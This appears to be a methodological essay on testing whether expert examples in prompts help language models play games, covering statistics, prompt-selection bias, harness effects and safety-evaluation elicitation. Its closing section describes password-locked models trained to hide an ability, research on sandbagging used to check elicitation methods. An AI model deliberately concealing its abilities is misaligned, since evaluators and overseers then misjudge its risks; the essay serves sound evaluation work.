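- **Same instructions.** Both prompts state the rules, the goal, the notation and the answer format in the same words. Otherwise the examples may only supply what the instructions left out, as they probably did in some *LMAct* tasks.
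- **Same starting positions.** The model plays each position once with each prompt, against the same opponent with the same random seed.
- **Several sets of examples.** The evaluator draws them at random from the expert's games and shows each set in more than one order. No test position appears among them, even as a mirror image.
- **Equal token budgets.** The model has the same room for its reply with both prompts.
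- **Separate counts of errors.** The record distinguishes badly formatted replies, illegal moves and poor legal moves.

Other settings, such as whether to ask for written reasoning, should suit prompts both with and without demonstrations. *LMAct* instead chose its settings with a demonstration in the prompt.

Using several sets of examples matters more than it may seem. Suppose the model's true win rate varies from one set to another, with a standard deviation of 6 points. If the evaluator plays 1,000 games with a single set, the standard error of the estimate for a typical set is

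√(6² + 50²/1,000) = 6.2 points,

where 50 points is the standard deviation of a single win-or-lose game when the win rate is near 50%. If the evaluator instead plays 100 games with each of ten sets, it is

√(6²/10 + 50²/1,000) = 2.5 points.

Both designs use the same number of games, but with the first we can't tell whether that particular set of examples was bad or whether examples harm play in general.

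An evaluator can give prompts with and without examples an equal token budget in two ways. Allowing the same number of tokens for each reply shows how the examples affect the model's play. If the budget also counts the tokens in the prompt, the comparison shows whether the examples are a good use of tokens, since the model must process them again at every move. The evaluator could instead use those tokens to ask for several answers to a prompt without examples and take a vote.

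Either way, the evaluator should check whether the limit affects the result. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems complete long tasks, did this in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). It tested Claude Opus 4.5 with two harnesses and gave it 8 million tokens in each. With one harness, Claude Code, the scores hadn't clearly levelled off by the limit. METR raised the budget to 32 million and got almost the same result, so the limit probably had little effect. A similar check would help explain o1-preview's collapse in the *LMAct* grid world.

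The separate counts show what kind of help or harm the examples did. Suppose a test of 1,000 fixed positions gives these invented results.

| Reply | Bare prompt | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong format | 1% | 9% |
| Illegal move | 2% | 3% |
| Legal but poor move | 22% | 18% |
| Optimal move | 75% | 70% |

With examples, the share of optimal moves falls by 5 points, but among legal moves it rises slightly, from 77% (75/97) to 80% (70/88). The examples mainly damaged the format of the answers, which a clearer instruction or a harness that accepts more formats might fix. The comparison among legal moves is only approximate, since the model may have given its badly formatted replies in the hardest positions.

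Measures of playing style, such as how often a model raises, are less useful. In the poker games of *BotzoneBench*, a set of eight games described below, Gemini 3 Pro Preview checked most often and raised least often of five leading models, and it also reached the highest level. An evaluator who found that examples made a model raise less often would still need to check whether it now raised too rarely.

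### How many games are enough

Suppose a model wins 52 of 100 games with a bare prompt and 44 of 100 with examples. If the two sets of games are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.52 × 0.48/100 + 0.44 × 0.56/100) = 0.070,

or about 7 points. The 95% confidence interval for the demonstration effect runs from about −22 to +6 points. These games are therefore consistent with serious harm, no effect or a modest benefit.

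The evaluator can work out beforehand how many games the test needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 8 points at the usual 5% level, each prompt needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.52 × 0.48 + 0.44 × 0.56)/0.08² ≈ 608 games.

If the true difference between two prompts is 8 points, a test with 100 games per prompt has only about a 21% chance of finding a significant difference. The observed difference has to reach about 14 points to be significant, so any significant result will exaggerate the true difference by more than two-thirds.

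The same calculation works for games with draws. In the first section's invented tic-tac-toe example, the demonstration effect was −0.15, with 100 games for each prompt. The standard error is about 0.12, so the effect could easily be due to chance.

Pairing the starting positions can reduce the number of games. Suppose the 52 wins and the 44 wins came from the same 100 positions:

| | Wins with examples | Doesn't win with examples |
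|---|---|---|
| **Wins with bare prompt** | 36 | 16 |
| **Doesn't win with bare prompt** | 8 | 40 |

Only the 24 positions with different results carry information about the difference. If b and c are the two kinds of disagreement and n is the number of positions, the standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n = √(24 − 0.64)/100 = 0.048.

This is about 5 points instead of 7. The 8-point difference still isn't significant (an exact test gives p = 0.15), but detecting a difference that size now takes about 287 positions, or 574 games in total instead of 1,216. How much pairing helps depends on how strongly the starting position determines the result. Here the two prompts lead to the same result on 76 positions. If their results were unrelated, they would match on about 50, and pairing would not reduce the number of games needed.

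Repeated games don't always add information. If the model always picks its most likely reply and the opponent is also deterministic, 100 games from one position will all be identical. Moves within a game are also related, because one early mistake can affect all the later moves. *BotzoneBench* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collected 177,047 moves from 6,403 games, or about 28 per game. An evaluator who treated every move as independent would greatly overstate the precision of the result.

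### The best of several prompts

Evaluators often try several prompts and report the best result. Suppose eight prompts all have a true win rate of 50%, and the evaluator plays 100 games with each. The standard error of each result is 5 points, and the highest of the eight results is on average 1.42 standard errors above the true rate. The best prompt will therefore appear to win about 57% of games. The table shows how this overestimate grows with the number of prompts.

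| Prompts tried | Best result, 100 games each | Best result, 1,000 games each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52.8% | 50.9% |
| 4 | 55.1% | 51.6% |
| 8 | 57.1% | 52.3% |
| 16 | 58.8% | 52.8% |
| 32 | 60.3% | 53.3% |

The chosen prompt needs to be tested in new games, with positions that weren't used to choose it. In this example, it would average about 50% in those games. If the prompts really differ, the chosen one may keep some of its lead, but it will usually lose part of it.

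Reporting only selected results can make examples seem to help or hurt when they have no effect. An evaluator who tests eight sets of examples and compares the best with a single prompt without examples will find a false benefit of about 7 points. Reporting the worst set instead will show a false harm of the same size. The AI Security Institute has its researchers report negative results as well as positive ones, which makes this kind of selection easier to spot.

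A prompt can also do well on the questions used to choose it and then badly on new ones. Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, ran the same automatic search for instructions and examples on six models. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.3 70B scored 68.5% with a simple instruction to reason step by step and 56.5% with the prompt found by one of the searches. That search had only 35 questions for comparing candidate prompts. A score on 35 questions has a standard error of about 8 points, so the search could easily have chosen a poor prompt that scored well by chance.

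Results can vary widely even when the prompting method stays the same. Wong, Bäck and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models on Dynamic Tasks*, tested four open models on four small games. The basic prompt contained the game's manual, the legal actions and the history so far. Other versions added the model's reflections on its own play, plus either rules of thumb that it revised between episodes or a planner that looked up to three steps ahead. None of these versions added expert examples. The table shows median scores in rock paper scissors over three runs, with the range in brackets. The opponent favoured some moves over others, so a good player could learn to exploit it.

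| Model | Basic prompt | Reflection and rules of thumb | Reflection and planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 17.15 (16.00–17.85) | 26 (12–36) | 17 (15–28) |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 16.50 (16.40–19.05) | 18 (15–26) | 11 (10–33) |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 18.80 (17.50–19.15) | 20 (15–21) | 20.05 (19.50–20.25) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22.20 (21.55–25.05) | 29 (15–30) | 30 (27–37) |

An evaluator who saw only the best run for Llama 3 8B with rules of thumb would conclude that a good prompt raises a small model's score far above the basic score of a model almost nine times its size. The worst run alone would suggest that the same method ruins the small model's play.

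Wong and colleagues conclude that advanced prompting can help a great deal but is unstable. Part of the variation may come from how they averaged the scores. They describe each score as an average over all the episodes in a run, and the basic scores include fractions, as expected. But every score for reflection with rules of thumb, in all four games and for all four models, is a whole number. An average over 20 episodes would rarely be whole, so these scores may come from single episodes, which vary more than averages do.

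The extra text also lowered some scores consistently. In a slot-machine game with two options, DeepSeek-R1 14B scored between 40.55 and 41.40 with the basic prompt and between 29 and 33 with reflection and the planner. Counting past rewards is enough to play this game well. Like expert examples, advice from the model's own planner can interfere with a simple method that already works.

### How a shared prompt can reverse a ranking

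A prompt that helps one model and hurts another can change which of them looks stronger. The win rates below are invented.

| Prompt | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 60% | 54% | 50% |
| Shared few-shot | 50% | 57% | 62% |
| Demonstration effect | −10 | +3 | +12 |

With the bare prompt, the models rank A, B, C from best to worst. With the shared examples, they rank C, B, A. If each model uses whichever prompt suits it better, they rank C, A, B. Each ranking is correct for the conditions under which it was measured.

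Choosing the prompt with the best average across models can still favor some models over others, because the best prompt depends on which models are tested. If the evaluator tests only models A and B, the bare prompt has the higher average (57.0% against 53.5%), and A ranks above B. Adding model C gives the few-shot prompt the higher average (56.3% against 54.7%), and B then ranks above A.

Showing that two models respond differently to examples also takes more games than measuring either response. The demonstration effects of A and B differ by 13 points, but this difference is calculated from four win rates. With 100 games for each, its standard error is about 10 points. An 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 457 games for each combination of model and prompt, or 1,828 in total.

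On written tasks, prompts that suit one model often don't suit another. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) summarises earlier findings that harmless format changes moved models by up to eight places on a leaderboard, and that the best prompt templates didn't carry over even within a model family. In another study it cites, the models' rankings of the prompts had an agreement score of 0.238, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings).

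Aali and colleagues found a reversal between two leading models of early 2025. The table gives their percentage accuracy on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions.

| Prompt | o3 Mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark prompt | 77.1 | 76.3 |
| Restructured, no examples | 78.4 | 77.7 |
| Step-by-step instruction, no examples | 76.2 | 79.7 |
| Examples found by search | 76.5 | 80.1 |
| Instructions and examples found by search | 76.1 | 80.6 |

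Claude had already moved ahead of o3 Mini when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning without any examples, so the examples didn't reverse the ranking. A reader who compared only the restructured prompt with the last two rows could miss this. o3 Mini is a reasoning model and hardly needed to be told to reason. The first two gaps are less than 1 point, well within the margin of error, so o3 Mini may never have been ahead.

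### One standard prompt or equal tuning

*BotzoneBench*, from February 2026, tests models on five board games and three games with hidden information, including poker and mahjong. Every model gets the same prompt template, which gives the rules, the position, the legal moves and the required answer format, but no advice on strategy. Each model plays ordinary game programs arranged in levels, starting with one that moves at random, and goes up a level whenever it wins at least half of its decisive games. To reduce the effect of luck, the harness uses the same 32 random seeds for every match-up and has the model play each seat equally often.

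The template seems to have dealt with the format problem. Li and colleagues report that every model, including the smallest, with 7 billion parameters, followed the rules and gave valid answers. This would make *BotzoneBench* a good benchmark for testing expert examples, since any change in the results would mostly reflect the quality of play. Li and colleagues didn't run that test, and they don't establish how much of a model's score comes from the prompt.

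The levels are less precise than they look. The paper gives 32 games per opponent for board games in one place and 100 in another. If a level had one opponent and 32 decisive games, a model with a true win rate of 45% would still pass about a third of the time.

The same conditions can also suit some models better than others. Li and colleagues gave every model a limit of 300 seconds per move, and left out the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B because it often exceeded that limit in long mahjong games.

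*lmgame-Bench* (May 2025) tests 13 models on six video games, using added software that describes the screen in words and keeps a record of earlier play. For each game, a search program looks for the prompt with the best average score across the models. The models therefore still share a prompt, but the choice of prompt can depend on which models are in the pool, as in the invented example above.

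The added software made the games more informative, raising the share of runs that beat random play from 60% to 86.7%. It also changed the order of two leading models in Candy Crush, a game of matching coloured sweets. Gemini 2.5 Pro led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 177 to 126 without the software, but trailed by 416 to 484 with it. Each score is an average of only three runs, and the runs varied widely, so neither lead is reliable.

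Aali and colleagues came closer to equal tuning by running the same search methods separately for each model. Each method had the same number of trials per model and the same data, and the search did not use the final test questions. When each model used its best prompt, the rankings changed on five of seven benchmarks. These results are slightly inflated, because the researchers picked the best of the five prompting methods by their test scores. Nearly all the gain over the standard prompt came from the step-by-step instruction. On average across all the models and benchmarks, the standard prompt scored 60.5%, the step-by-step instruction 66.2% and the two search methods, taken together, 66.3%.

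A standard prompt takes little work, is easy to repeat, and leaves the evaluator little room to favour a model. It measures how well these models do when someone uses them in the same way. It can't show which one has the greater ability, because the prompt may suit one model better than another. A few-shot prompt isn't a safe default either, since Pushkin and colleagues' results, described earlier, suggest that it can understate what stronger models do with simpler instructions.

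Tuning each model's prompt equally gives a better estimate of ability, but "equal" is hard to define. Two models can get the same number of trial prompts while one uses ten times as many tokens, or the search method may have been developed on one family of models. A reasonable procedure is to give each model the same number of candidate prompts and trial games, include the bare prompt among the candidates, fix the chosen prompt, and then test it on new games. Results from a standard prompt are worth publishing alongside the tuned ones, since the difference shows how much each model depends on its prompt.

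### Two harnesses for GPT-6 Astra

The clearest recent example of a harness effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of turn-based puzzle games that give the player no instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the same model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. The scores reflect both whether the model solves the games and how few actions it needs compared with people.

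With the Standard harness, the model writes notes and decides which to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by the model's developer to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to condense long histories so that the model can still use them. The table gives the scores at several levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
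|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different levels of reasoning effort, but the gap is still 36 points when both are at the maximum. Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. More reasoning didn't always help with the Standard harness, where low effort scored well below none. The better results also cost less, at about $17,000 to $23,000 per test compared with $26,000 to $50,000.

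An earlier experiment suggests why. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) described a test of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. The model could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of dropping them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much. OpenAI was testing its own model and had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra are consistent with OpenAI's findings.

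Comparing scores from different harnesses can be misleading. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. That comparison suggests a gain of 92 points. When both models use the Standard harness, the gain is 55 points, which is still very large.

ARC Prize now reports results from both the Standard harness, which compares models through the same simple interface, and the Provider Adapter, which lets a model use its developer's own tools. Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter is the better estimate of what it can do, but its 62.7% on the Standard harness is better for comparing it with a model tested only on that harness.

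A developer's own harness isn't always better than a general-purpose one. METR compared its general-purpose harnesses with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI designed for their own models. It measured each model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon with Claude Code than with METR's harness in 50.7% of samples, while GPT-5 had a longer one with Codex in only 14.5%. In preliminary tests, the two models also did better with different general-purpose harnesses, so using the same one for both could favour either model.

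### Failed few-shot attempts in safety evaluations

A safety evaluator may want to know whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer system. Suppose the evaluator puts three expert solutions in the prompt and the model fails all 50 attempts. If the attempts are independent, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the success rate with this prompt is below about 6%. That may not be low enough, because a model with a 1% success rate has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

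The failures are also weak evidence of how the model would play with other prompts. Even correct expert examples could have caused them, by making the model break the answer format, leading it to copy steps that don't fit, or replacing a method that works for it. The evaluator should at least try a prompt with clear instructions and no examples, and read the failed attempts to see what went wrong.

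METR (2024) set out guidelines for doing this, while describing them as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". The evaluator improves the prompt and harness on one set of tasks and then tests the result on another. METR divides the remaining failures into three kinds:

- **Spurious failures** have a simple fix that works on nearly any task. Examples are bad formatting, refusals and software bugs. The evaluator fixes them and runs the task again, or counts the attempt as a success.
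- **Real failures** have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea. The evaluator tries to reduce them on the practice tasks, but counts any that remain in the final test.
- **Trade-offs** have a fix that may cause trouble elsewhere. For instance, a model that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to hurry may cause mistakes on other tasks.

When examples make a model play worse, the harm could be a spurious failure, a trade-off or a real limitation. A wrong answer format is usually a spurious failure. If one set of examples helps on some tasks and hurts on others, that is a trade-off, and the evaluator could use different prompts for different tasks. A model that misjudges positions with every prompt the evaluator tries is more likely to have a real limitation. The guidelines also advise comparing scores on the practice tasks with those on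 the final test. If the practice scores are much higher, the prompt may fit the practice tasks too closely, and a less specialised version might do better on the final test.

Even good prompting may miss what a model could do after more training. In Zhang and colleagues' energy-planning game, a model with two optimal demonstrations in its prompt had a shortfall of about 16%, which fine-tuning on expert play cut to 3%. The training may have taught a new skill rather than revealed an existing one. For safety, this distinction may not matter much if someone who stole the model could train it in the same way. METR's guidelines call for at least basic fine-tuning in instruction following, tool use and general competence as an agent. In a companion report, METR (2024) describes adding a safety margin to allow for later improvements.

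Fine-tuning on expert examples doesn't establish an upper limit on a model's abilities either. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* notes that a model might do better with strategies no human would use than by imitating human demonstrations, and that fine-tuning might need more examples than the evaluator has. The first problem also applies to examples in a prompt.

Evaluators can check how strongly a failure suggests a missing ability by testing a model whose ability they already know. *The Elicitation Game* trained language models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tested whether elicitation techniques could recover it. An evaluator could do the same with a game by training a model to play well only when given a password, then prompting it with expert examples but no password. If the model still played badly, another model's bad play after seeing expert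 examples would be poor evidence that it lacked the ability. This check is imperfect because an ability hidden on purpose may be easier or harder to recover than one a model has never shown.

Showing that a model can do a dangerous task can take less evidence than showing that expert examples made it worse. Suppose the model that failed all 50 attempts with expert examples succeeds in 4 of 50 with a bare prompt. The difference could be chance (p = 0.12), so it doesn't establish that the examples did harm. But the four successes, if genuine, show that the model can do the task.
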